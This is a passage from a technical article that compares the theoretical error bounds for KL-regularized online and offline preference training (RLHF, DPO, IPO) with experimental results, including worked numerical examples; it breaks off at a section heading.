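# Online and Offline Preference Training: Do Experiments Match the Theory of KL-Regularized RLHF?

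## The training methods and the objective they share

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers show pairs of responses to people or to another model, ask which response in each pair is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred responses. The original procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but simpler methods that skip the reinforcement learning have spread since 2023. Offline training uses a fixed set of compared responses and never samples from the model during training. Online training, in the loosest sense, draws new responses from the model as it changes.

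Online training costs more than offline training, but it usually produces better models. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites eight papers from 2024 that report this advantage. Other, mathematical papers prove upper bounds on how far each kind of training falls short of the best attainable model. These bounds can be used to predict when online training should produce better models and by how much. Comparing the bounds with experiments takes care, because papers use "online" for different procedures and seldom measure the quantity that the theorems bound.

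### From comparisons to rewards

In the theory, a language model is a policy, which is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. A whole response counts as one action, so the learner sees a prompt, chooses one response and receives one reward. This setup is called a contextual bandit. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Some of the experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) use Anthropic's dialogue data, which contain 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair.

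Almost all of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The model also can't represent circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

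In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) assume that the true reward r⋆ lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, labelers would still prefer the worst possible response to the best one 27% of the time. A single label is therefore weak evidence, and the theorems are largely about how many labels a learner needs and which responses should be labeled.

To estimate rewards from labels, one picks the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. In practice that function is a neural network, usually the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a number. Theorists often use a linear reward model instead, r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where the known function φ maps a prompt and response to d features and θ contains the features' unknown weights. The linear form makes it easier to see what can be learned from comparisons. If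 one feature is length and both responses in every pair are equally long, the data provide no information about the weight on length, however many pairs there are. Coverage, or how well the training responses represent those the target policy would give, is a more general form of this concern.

### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

Preference training does not simply maximize reward. The standard objective, which Xiong and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both use, is

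J(π) = E(r⋆(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

with the average taken over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Here π₀ is the reference policy, the fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The KL coefficient β is a setting that the developer chooses; the KL divergence is an outcome, and two runs with the same β can end up at very different distances from the reference.

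Rafailov and colleagues include the KL penalty because a learned reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and because a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. As an example, Xiong and colleagues say that a policy maximizing a "safety reward" without the penalty would refuse to answer anything.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt the best policy is the reference policy with every probability reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

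π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r⋆(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this back into the objective gives J(π⋆) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The left-hand side is the suboptimality gap, the quantity that the error bounds limit.

Take a prompt with only three possible responses, and invented probabilities and rewards:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
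|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.60 × 1, 0.30 × 1.65 and 0.10 × 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 1.37, gives the fourth column. A, the most likely response before training, is still the most likely, and the policy is 0.07 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1, the exponent for C is 10 instead of 1, so its weight is about 2,200, compared with 0.60 for A. The policy gives C almost every time and is 2.18 nats from the reference. Expected reward is 0.25 under the reference, 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

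A small β also magnifies errors in the estimated reward. Overestimating A's reward by 0.1 multiplies A's weight by about 1.1 at β = 1 and by about 2.7 at β = 0.1. This is one reason β appears in the error bounds.

### Four training methods

Classical RLHF uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers first fit a reward model r̂ to the comparisons. The policy then generates responses, each response scores r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and PPO makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The second term, averaged over responses, is the KL penalty. In addition to the policy, PPO requires a reward model, a copy of the reference policy π₀ and a network that predicts expected reward. Xiong and colleagues describe the method as unstable and hard to tune.

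Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model and without sampling. It starts from the formula for π⋆ and solves it for the reward, which comes to β log(π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. That leaves a formula for the probability of each label in terms of the policy alone. Its negative logarithm is the DPO loss for one pair:

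L = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ).

Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. With unlimited data covering every prompt and response, DPO would reach the same π⋆ that PPO aims for, but real datasets fall far short of this coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that the KL divergence in the objective is an average over the policy's own responses, which offline DPO never samples. Its β scales log-ratios for responses in the dataset and doesn't directly limit how far the policy moves on other responses.

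Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps the KL penalty but replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability of beating a response from some fixed policy, a number between 0 and 1. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the loss for one pair as

( log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2β) )².

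IPO regresses the difference in log-ratios on a fixed target. Suppose many judges compare the same two responses, 73% of them choose the first, and β = 0.1. DPO's loss on that pair is lowest when the difference in log-ratios is about 10, while IPO's is lowest at 2.3. If every judge chooses the first response, DPO's loss has no minimum and training keeps pushing the two log-ratios apart whatever β is, while IPO's loss is lowest at a difference of 5. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid this failure. The same β therefore constrains IPO and DPO policies to the reference with different strength, so a β from one method's experiments does not carry over to the other's.

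Iterative DPO applies the DPO loss in rounds of sampling, labelling and updating. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, an exact source of preferences labels them, and minimizing the loss on that batch produces the next policy. Xiong and colleagues instead fit each new policy to all the labels gathered so far and use a different policy to generate the second response.

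Both keep the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout. Other implementations reset the reference to the previous round's policy, and Xiong and colleagues object that the small steps then add up until the reward dominates. The calculation for exact rewards supports this, since k rounds with a reset reference lead to π₀ · exp(k·r⋆/β), up to normalization, which is the solution for a KL coefficient of β/k. For example, three rounds at β = 0.1 give the same policy as one round at β ≈ 0.033.

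### What papers mean by "online"

Online training, in every sense of the term, samples responses from the current policy (on-policy sampling). The procedures differ in who or what labels those responses, which determines what new information the learner can get.

For Xiong and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, online labelling means collecting new labels from the source treated as ground truth. For a deployed product, that source is usually people. Xiong and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 team ran RLHF on a roughly weekly cadence, with crowdworkers comparing responses from the newest models. In experiments, a large model usually provides the labels instead. Each label is a new observation of r⋆ on responses that the current policy is likely to give. If the policy has started to exploit an error in its estimate of the reward, the next batch of labels contains evidence of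 that error. In the theorems on online learning, including those in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the sample size is the number of these labels.

Song and colleagues use "online" in a weaker sense, as do Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. In their setting, a proxy reward or preference model, trained once on the fixed dataset, labels whatever the policy generates. Classical PPO is also online in this sense. These labels add no new information about r⋆, because everything the proxy contains about people's preferences came from the comparisons that an offline method would use directly.

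The policy does get the proxy's extrapolation to responses outside the dataset, and the developer can measure and penalize the KL divergence on the policy's actual output. Tang and colleagues say for this reason that an online advantage is not a foregone conclusion, as it would be in ordinary reinforcement learning with a true reward on tap. Bounds that count fresh labels have no bearing on such a comparison. The theory that does apply, such as that of Song and colleagues, asks how well a reward learned from fixed data holds up on the responses that the trained policy gives. (Song and colleagues set methods with new labels apart as "hybrid", a word that Xiong and colleagues reserve for adding new labels to an existing offline dataset.)

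The remaining procedure takes its labels from an outside judge, typically a stronger language model. The usual example is DPO with online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues published in 2024. The judge learned from other data, so its labels add new information, but that information is about the judge's own preferences. If the same judge also scores the final models, its preferences are the ground truth by definition, and the bounds for fresh labels apply. If people do the scoring, collecting more labels does not remove the judge's systematic biases. Kim and colleagues assume exact labels in their analysis, and they cite work in which repeated training on one AI annotator led to overfitting or degeneracy.

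### How experiments keep score

The suboptimality gap can't be computed with human raters because r⋆ is unobserved. Some experiments therefore replace human judgement with a gold reward model, a large model treated as the ground truth. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model, relabelled their datasets with it, and gave the smaller models in the comparison only those labels. They then used the gold model to score the results. This design can reveal over-optimization, the fall in true quality when a policy is optimized too far against a proxy reward. Their gold model takes both responses at once and outputs a preference, so its preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

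A more common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, often a language model, prefers the policy's response to one from a fixed baseline. On Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67% to 70% of comparisons between DPO and PPO, depending on its instructions. The raters agreed with each other on 65%. With the simpler instructions, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

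AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark used repeatedly in the experiments, includes a correction for that bias. For each of 805 instructions, a GPT-4 model compares the evaluated model's response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled version fits a regression to separate the effect of length on these judgments, and reports the win rate the regression predicts for responses of equal length.

Neither version of the win rate includes the KL penalty, so a policy can win more often and still have a lower regularized objective. In the three-response example, suppose β = 1 and two training runs produce the two policies in the table. The policy that nearly always answers C beats the other on 89% of prompts if the judge always picks the higher reward and splits ties, or on 64% if the judge is as noisy as Bradley–Terry implies. But its regularized objective is 0.99 − 2.18 = −1.19, compared with 0.38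 − 0.07 = 0.31 for the other policy and 0.25 for the untrained reference.

The reward–KL frontier, which plots the best reward at each KL divergence, avoids this difficulty. If one method's frontier lies above another's at every KL divergence, that method also has the higher objective at every β, because the penalty is the same at equal KL divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues drew such frontiers in 2023 for GPT-2-large, a small model even then, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs, offline DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. PPO did not lack information about the reward in that case, so the result probably reflects how well the PPO implementations of the time optimized. A year later, Tang and colleagues used the same IPO loss online and offline and found that the online version generally did better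 at equal KL divergence. They plotted win rate under the gold model, which does not account for the margin of each win and so ranks policies slightly differently from mean reward.

### Symbols for the KL coefficient

The papers agree on the objective and disagree on its letters.

| Source | Symbol | In terms of β | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues; Song and colleagues | β | β | none |
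| Tang and colleagues | β | β | the main text prints IPO's target as β/2 |
| Calandriello and colleagues | τ | β | IPO's target appears as τ⁻¹/2 |
| Xiong and colleagues | η | β | their own β multiplies an uncertainty term |
| Kim and colleagues | γ | β | Xiong and colleagues use γ for another constant |
| Zhao and colleagues | η | 1/β | the text calls η the regularization coefficient |

The β/2 in Tang and colleagues' loss looks like a mistake for 1/(2β). They describe a larger β as stronger regularization, which fits 1/(2β) but not β/2, and the general form of the loss in their appendix also implies 1/(2β). At their usual setting of β = 0.1, this changes the target from 0.05 to 5.

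The two uses of η are easier to confuse because the papers share two authors. In Xiong and colleagues' notation, η = 0.1 means β = 0.1, while in Zhao and colleagues' notation it means β = 10. The latter's requirement of order η/ε labels for a suboptimality gap of ε is therefore of order 1/(βε) when written in terms of β.

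## What the error bounds predict about online and offline training

Xiong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the suboptimality gap for offline training, for training that adds online labels to an offline dataset, and for online training that explores deliberately and needs no offline data. All their proofs depend on how much uncertainty about the difference between the best policy and the reference policy remains after the labelled comparisons. According to this theory, online training helps to the extent that new labels reduce this uncertainty faster than more offline labels would.

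### From labels to errors in the reward

The theorems assume the linear reward model, with d known features and true weights θ⋆. No feature vector is longer than 1, and θ⋆ is no longer than a constant B. A label on the pair (y₁, y₂) carries information about θ⋆ only along the feature difference z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The covariance matrix of n comparisons adds up these differences:

Σ = λI + z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ,

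where the small constant λ keeps the matrix invertible. For any direction v in feature space, the uncertainty norm is

u(v) = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

If the two responses in each of the n pairs differ by the same unit vector, the uncertainty norm of that vector is about 1/√n. For a unit vector orthogonal to all the differences, the norm stays at 1/√λ however large the dataset grows.

Let θ̂ be the weights that make the observed labels most probable. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated reward along v is at most u(v) times the error of θ̂ on the training pairs. A known result on maximum likelihood limits that training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

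w = C · √((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²),

where C is an unspecified constant. This w is the confidence width. (Xiong and colleagues write it as β, though it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

The constant γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^−B) is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a reward difference of B. When two rewards lie far apart, judges nearly always choose the same response, and their labels give little information about the size of the difference. At B = 1, γ is 0.197. At B = 5, it is 0.0066, and the theorems require about 870 times as many labels as at B = 1. The confidence width depends on the number of features and the scale of the rewards, but not on which responses the labellers compared, so coverage enters the bounds only through u.

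### The offline bound

Suppose training returns the exact best policy π̂ for an estimated reward r̂. The suboptimality gap then splits into

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = E_π⋆(r⋆ − r̂) + E_π̂(r̂ − r⋆) − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂).

On average, the estimated reward undervalues the best policy's responses by E_π⋆(r⋆ − r̂) and overvalues the learned policy's responses by E_π̂(r̂ − r⋆). Overvaluation is harder to control because training picks π̂ for its high estimated reward, and so favours responses whose reward is overestimated.

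The standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which lowers each estimated reward by its uncertainty:

r̂(x, y) = ⟨θ̂, φ(x, y)⟩ − w · u(φ(x, y) − ν).

The reference vector ν is usually the average feature vector of the reference policy, and it appears because comparisons identify only differences in reward. Apart from an offset that cancels, the lowered reward exceeds the true one with probability at most δ, so overvaluation adds nothing to the sum. However, lowering the reward can make the estimate undervalue the best policy's responses by up to twice the uncertainty penalty.

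Theorem 1 states the result in two versions. One subtracts the penalty response by response, as above, which has the practical advantage that PPO can optimize the lowered reward directly. The other penalizes the average uncertainty of the whole policy and gives a tighter bound:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2w · u(v⋆), where v⋆ = φ̄(π⋆) − φ̄(π₀).

Here φ̄(π) is the average feature vector of policy π's responses, so v⋆ is the direction from the reference policy to the best policy. A lack of data in other directions does not loosen this bound, so the dataset only needs to cover v⋆. Theorists call this condition single-policy coverage, and it is much weaker than requiring data on the whole feature space. If a fixed proportion c of the comparisons lie along v⋆, a gap of ε requires on the order of d/(cγ²ε²) labels.

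Theorem 1 also holds with any other policy in place of π⋆. If the comparison policy is the reference policy, v⋆ and the right-hand side both become zero. A policy trained with the averaged penalty is therefore at least as good as the reference, with high probability, even when the data are poor. The theorem does not extend this guarantee to standard DPO, which has no uncertainty penalty.

### The bound with online labels

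Theorem 2 concerns a procedure that starts from an offline dataset and runs for T rounds of m labels each. In every round the learner fits a reward to all the labels so far and computes the best policy for it. For each prompt, that policy gives one response, the reference policy gives the other, and the labeller compares them. At least one of the T policies then satisfies, with high probability,

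J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≲ √(d/(γ²m)) + w · u(v⋆) − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂),

where ≲ leaves out constants and logarithms, and u now uses the offline comparisons together with the online ones from earlier rounds.

The procedure protects against overvaluation by collecting new labels, not by lowering the reward estimate. The new labels expose errors that the policy has begun to exploit. The remaining overvaluation is √(d/(γ²m)), which shrinks as the batches grow.

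The other part, w · u(v⋆), is the coverage term from the offline bound, computed with a larger covariance matrix. Extra comparisons can only reduce an uncertainty norm, and these should reduce it in the direction of v⋆. Each one compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference, so as the current policy approaches π⋆, the feature differences align on average with v⋆.

Xiong and colleagues also derive an explicit rate. They assume that the offline data already cover v⋆, with a constant C_cov that is larger when coverage is worse, and that the offline and online datasets are similar in size. Their example is Meta's Llama 2, which used about 1.5 million offline comparisons and 1.4 million online ones. Under these assumptions, the number of labels is of order (d² + d·C_cov²)/(γ²ε²).

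That rate doesn't account for any coverage the online labels add, because the proof replaces the combined covariance matrix with the offline one, which keeps the bound valid but looser. Theorem 2 therefore proves that the procedure works, but the claim that online labels improve coverage depends on the alignment argument above. Xiong and colleagues expect the claim to hold in many average cases and look to experiments for partial support.

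### A worked example

Suppose the reward has two features, and each comparison in the offline dataset differs by one unit along a single feature. Of 1,000 comparisons, 990 inform feature 1 and 10 inform feature 2. The direction from the reference policy to the best policy is (0.6, 0.8), so feature 2 matters slightly more. Ignoring λ, the uncertainty norm is

u = √(0.36/990 + 0.64/10) ≈ 0.254.

Nearly all of the norm comes from having only 10 comparisons on feature 2. Replacing half of the comparisons on each feature with a total of 500 comparisons along (0.6, 0.8) keeps the dataset at 1,000 comparisons but lowers the norm to about 0.044, a factor of 5.7. If the original dataset had 500 comparisons on each feature, the same replacement would lower the norm only from 0.045 to 0.037, a factor of 1.2.

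| Dataset of 1,000 comparisons | Uncertainty norm | Equivalent comparisons along the target direction |
|---|---|---|
| 990 on feature 1, 10 on feature 2 | 0.254 | 16 |
| The same, half replaced | 0.044 | 508 |
| 500 on each feature | 0.045 | 500 |
| The same, half replaced | 0.037 | 750 |
| All along the target direction | 0.032 | 1,000 |

The last column is 1/u². In this bound, the lopsided dataset is equivalent to 16 well-aimed comparisons. Reaching a norm of 0.044 with more data of the same lopsided kind would take about 32,700 comparisons. In the balanced case, 1,500 offline comparisons would give the same bound as the mixed 1,000.

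Even a small amount of online data helps when coverage is poor. Replacing 100 of the lopsided comparisons with online ones lowers the norm from 0.254 to 0.094, and replacing another 400 lowers it to 0.044.

The example favours online training by assuming that the new comparisons already point towards the best policy. In a real first round, the policy comes from the offline data, and its estimate of feature 2 is based on 10 noisy labels. The policy might move in the wrong direction or hardly change its behaviour on feature 2. Later rounds can correct a wrong move, but they provide no information about feature 2 if the policy never varies it.

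### The bound with deliberate exploration

Theorem 3 deals with that danger by drawing the other response in each pair from a second policy instead of the reference policy. The learner chooses this second policy to differ from the current policy in the directions where the data are least informative. The second policy must also stay close enough to the current policy that its KL divergence from the current policy, multiplied by β, does not exceed the uncertainty about the difference between the two.

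Xiong and colleagues show that the best policy π⋆ satisfies this constraint with high probability. The second policy is the one the learner is most uncertain about among those that satisfy the constraint, so the learner is at least as uncertain about it as about π⋆. If the comparison with the second policy leaves little uncertainty, then little remains about π⋆ either. The argument doesn't require any assumption about an offline dataset.

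The number of rounds needed depends on how quickly comparisons reduce uncertainty. With λ = 1, a direction of length 1 has an uncertainty norm of 1 before any data and 0.5 after three unit comparisons along it. Uncertainty in each of the d directions stays large for only a few comparisons, so at least one of roughly d log d rounds must have little uncertainty left. Precisely, the number of rounds T must exceed d log T, which means about 36 rounds for 10 features and about 650 for 100.

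Each round uses m = d/(γ²ε²) labels, and the total is of order d²/(γ²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The target accuracy ε affects the batch size but not the number of rounds, so halving ε requires four times as many labels per round. A companion theorem for updating after every label gives a total of the same order, so on this analysis waiting for a full batch does not substantially increase the number of labels needed.

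The theorem guarantees that one round produces a good policy, but not which round. The last policy may be worse than an earlier one, so the algorithm uses a validation set to pick the best policy.

Nobody can compute the exploring policy exactly for a neural network, because the network's uncertainty has no closed-form expression. Xiong and colleagues list substitutes that developers already use, such as an earlier or later checkpoint, a different sampling temperature, or the best of n responses according to a reward model. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the current policy, with a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 nats for n = 8. These substitutes make the two responses differ, but not specifically in the directions with the least data.

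### Six predictions

The three theorems and the reasoning behind them suggest six patterns for experiments to look for.

1. Online labelling produces a smaller suboptimality gap than offline training at the same number of labels. Online labels concentrate on the differences between the reference policy and better policies, and offline labels fall wherever the dataset happens to put them. A test needs equal label counts, because extra labels would help under any theory.

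2. The gain is large where offline coverage is poor and small where it is good. In the two-feature example, the same 500 online labels improve the bound by a factor of 5.7 or of 1.2, depending on the dataset they replace. Equal gains over a narrow dataset and a diverse one would count against this prediction.

3. Offline training becomes harder as β falls. The label counts above don't contain β, but the best policy does depend on it. A smaller β moves π⋆ further from the reference policy, towards responses that an offline dataset is less likely to contain.

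4. A limited number of rounds is enough. The theory needs about d log d of them, whatever the desired accuracy. Since the effective number of features in a language model's reward is unknown, the bound can't say whether three rounds are enough or thirty. It does suggest that later rounds bring smaller gains.

5. Deliberate exploration matters when coverage is poor. With a diverse offline dataset, sampling from the current and reference policies suffices. Without one, a learner that never explores may miss the directions it most needs.

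6. The order of the data does not matter. The likelihood and the covariance matrix are both sums over comparisons, and a sum is the same in any order. If a developer saved all the labels from an online run, shuffled them and trained a fresh policy on the whole set, the bound on the reward error would be the same.

The three-response example from the previous section shows how much β can change the offline bound. If each response is its own feature and both responses in each of 1,000 offline pairs are drawn from the reference policy, the uncertainty norm of v⋆ is 0.009 at β = 1 and 0.066 at β = 0.1. The offline bound is thus 7.5 times larger at β = 0.1, and reducing it to its value at β = 1 would take 56 times as many labels.

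Replacing half of those pairs with pairs that contain one response from π⋆ and one from the reference reduces the norm by 6% at β = 1 and by 42% at β = 0.1. The advantage of online labels should therefore grow as β falls, which is a more specific prediction than that offline training gets harder. In this small example the growth soon levels off, because the reference policy already gives the best response 10% of the time. Coverage can get much worse when the reference almost never gives the best responses.

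The claim about order applies to learners that fit all their labels together, as Xiong and colleagues' do, but not to Kim and colleagues' iterative DPO, which updates only on the newest batch. Order also matters while labels are being collected, because the early ones determine which responses the learner samples later.

### What an upper bound can establish

The actual error may be far below its upper bound. If one theorem limits the offline gap to 0.5 and another limits the online gap to 0.2, the true gaps could still be 0.05 offline and 0.15 online. Proving that online training is better requires a lower bound showing that every offline method has an error above the online upper bound on some problem. Xiong and colleagues have no such result. Kim and colleagues proved one in 2026 for learners restricted to pairs from the reference policy, but it also describes the worst case, so it can't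 be used to predict what will happen on a particular dataset.

The numerical values of these bounds are of little use. In the two-feature example, if B = 1 and C = 1 and we drop the minor terms of the confidence width, the width is about 7.2 and the offline bound for the lopsided dataset is 3.6. With rewards between 0 and 1, even the untrained reference policy has a gap of at most 1, so a bound of 3.6 adds no information. After the replacement, the bound is 0.64. The ratio of the two values shows how coverage changes the bound, but we should not expect to measure a 5.7-fold improvement in a trained model.

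A term in an upper bound can also reflect the proof method more than the problem. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) later improved on the d²/ε² rate in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proving a rate of order 1/(βε) for learners that observe numerical rewards, again without a coverage condition. For a fixed β and a small enough gap, the new rate requires far fewer labels than the older one.

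The prediction about exploration is the most vulnerable to this problem. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed a learner that draws one response from its current best policy and the other from the reference policy. This is Theorem 2's sampling scheme without the offline dataset. They proved that the learner's average gap shrinks quickly even though it never seeks out uncertain responses.

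Exploration is unnecessary in principle for any fixed β because of the formula for the best policy, π⋆. With rewards between 0 and 1, π⋆ can't make any response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, so ordinary sampling from the reference policy will eventually produce every response that π⋆ gives. The error bound accounts for the wait with a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees little at the smaller value. An experiment in which exploration made no difference would fit the theory if β was large or the reference policy already gave good responses fairly often.

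The bounds are therefore better at predicting how the advantage of online training varies with conditions than at predicting which method will do better. Better results from online training alone are weak support for the covariance argument, because many other explanations predict them too. For instance, newer data might come from a better model, or repeated rounds might make optimization easier. It is a more demanding test to check whether the advantage shrinks with a diverse offline dataset, grows at low β and persists when the online data are shuffled and reused, because fewer other explanations predict these results.

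### Assumptions that experiments break

The theorems require a reward that is exactly linear in known features. A language model learns its features during training, and the true reward may not be linear in any fixed set of features. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, a theoretical comparison of offline RLHF and DPO, also covers rewards that are only approximately linear. In that case, the RLHF bound contains an extra error that more data cannot remove, while a suitable choice of β can limit the corresponding error in DPO's bound.

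Online data can also help in another way when the reward model is wrong. The model's best-fitting weights then depend on which responses the dataset contains, so labels on the current policy's responses can make the fit more accurate on the kinds of responses the policy produces. The covariance calculation leaves this effect out, so an experiment could find a benefit from online labels even where the calculation predicts almost none.

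Relying on d may also make DPO look easier to train than it is. Xiong and colleagues define d as the number of features of the reward, which may be simple even when the policy is complicated. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, the bound for classical RLHF likewise depends on the size of the reward model, but the bound for DPO depends on the size of the policy class.

The theorems also assume that the learner can optimize exactly, obtaining the policy π₀ · exp(r̂/β)/Z from an estimated reward r̂ without error. Gradient methods approach the optimum exponentially fast in the simplified settings of that comparison, but real training runs stop after a few passes through the data. An online run may also take more gradient steps than the offline run, or start each round from the previous policy. Either difference can change the outcome even if the online labels are no better.

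Many experiments also pair responses differently from Theorem 2. In the theorem, each pair has one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, so the labels help estimate the difference in reward between the two policies. If both responses come from the current policy, as in Kim and colleagues' version of iterative DPO, the labels rank that policy's responses against each other. As the policy concentrates on similar answers, the feature differences shrink and each label provides less information about the reward.

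Pessimism is the assumption that most affects offline training. Xiong and colleagues show how to make DPO pessimistic by adding a term to the difference in scaled log-ratios inside the loss. The term is the uncertainty of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response. With it, the policy needs a smaller increase in probability for a preferred response when the data contain little information about that response. The uncertainty is hard to estimate, and one heuristic is to train five reward models and penalize their disagreement. The offline baseline in Xiong and colleagues' experiments is standard DPO, which omits the uncertainty term, so the guarantee in Theorem 1 does not cover the offline algorithm that their online method beats.

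Without pessimism, DPO can go wrong on responses outside its dataset, even with infinitely many labels. A policy can minimize the DPO loss and still put an arbitrary share of its probability on responses that the data source never produces. Xiong and colleagues conclude that DPO converges to π⋆ only if the data source has a nonzero probability of producing each response that π⋆ could give. Song and colleagues formalized this concern as coverage conditions.

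Theorists disagree about whether KL-regularized training needs pessimism. Wu and colleagues prove that an offline learner can succeed under single-policy coverage using its estimated reward without a pessimism penalty, though their guarantee again includes a factor exponential in 1/β. Others argue that the KL penalty does not prevent over-optimization under the same kind of coverage. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) supports them by constructing a one-decision problem in which the unpenalized estimate fails, although the learner observes rewards rather than preferences. The positive and negative results can both hold, because a guarantee with a large enough exponential factor permits failure at any realistic sample size. Xiong and colleagues ran their experiments at β = 0.1, where that factor is in the tens of thousands.

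## Experiments that collect new preference labels during training

An experiment tests the first prediction only if the online and offline methods receive equal numbers of labels from the same source. Xiong and colleagues met that condition in a small experiment published with their theorems. Two experiments from 2024 used stronger models and reported large advantages for online training, but their online and offline methods also learned from different labels.

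### Equal numbers of labels

In their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues use Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, an open model from 2023 with 3 billion parameters, as the policy. The prompts come from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data. The gold reward model is UltraRM-13B. All methods use a target KL coefficient of β = 0.1.

To build the offline dataset, they fine-tuned a copy of the 3B model on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, sampled two responses to each prompt and used UltraRM-13B to label each pair. Offline DPO trains on all 77,000 pairs that remained after filtering. The hybrid method starts with 25,000 of these pairs and replaces the other 52,000 with newly generated and labeled pairs. The first of its three rounds uses only offline pairs. In the other two, one response in each new pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, as in Theorem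 2.

Each round of the hybrid method restarts from the reference policy and trains on all the pairs collected so far. The final policy therefore has the same starting point and the same number of training pairs as offline DPO. The whole procedure still takes more compute, because it trains three policies and generates new responses.

The offline DPO baseline also had access to the ground truth beyond its 77,000 labels, since Xiong and colleagues used the gold model to choose its checkpoint. They did so because the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was usually not the one with the highest gold reward.

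| Method | Gold labels | Gold reward, HH-RLHF | Gold reward, UltraFeedback | Gold win rate over DPO | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | offline | 0.27 | −0.21 | – | – |
| Offline DPO | 77,000 offline | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% | 241 |
| RSO | 77,000 offline | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54% | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 offline | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63% | 240 |
| Hybrid | 25,000 offline, 52,000 new | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67% | 263 |

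Rewards are relative to the initial policy's reward. The first reward column and the win rates use 5,000 held-out HH-RLHF prompts. The UltraFeedback column uses 5,000 prompts from that dataset to test the policies outside their training distribution.

The hybrid method earns a higher reward than offline DPO, by 0.52 on HH-RLHF and 0.75 on UltraFeedback, as the first prediction implies. These figures exclude the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the hybrid policy's KL divergence from the reference would have to exceed the DPO policy's by 5.2 nats to cancel the 0.52 advantage in the regularized objective. Xiong and colleagues also report a better reward–KL frontier for the hybrid method than for offline DPO.

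### Most of the gain without new labels

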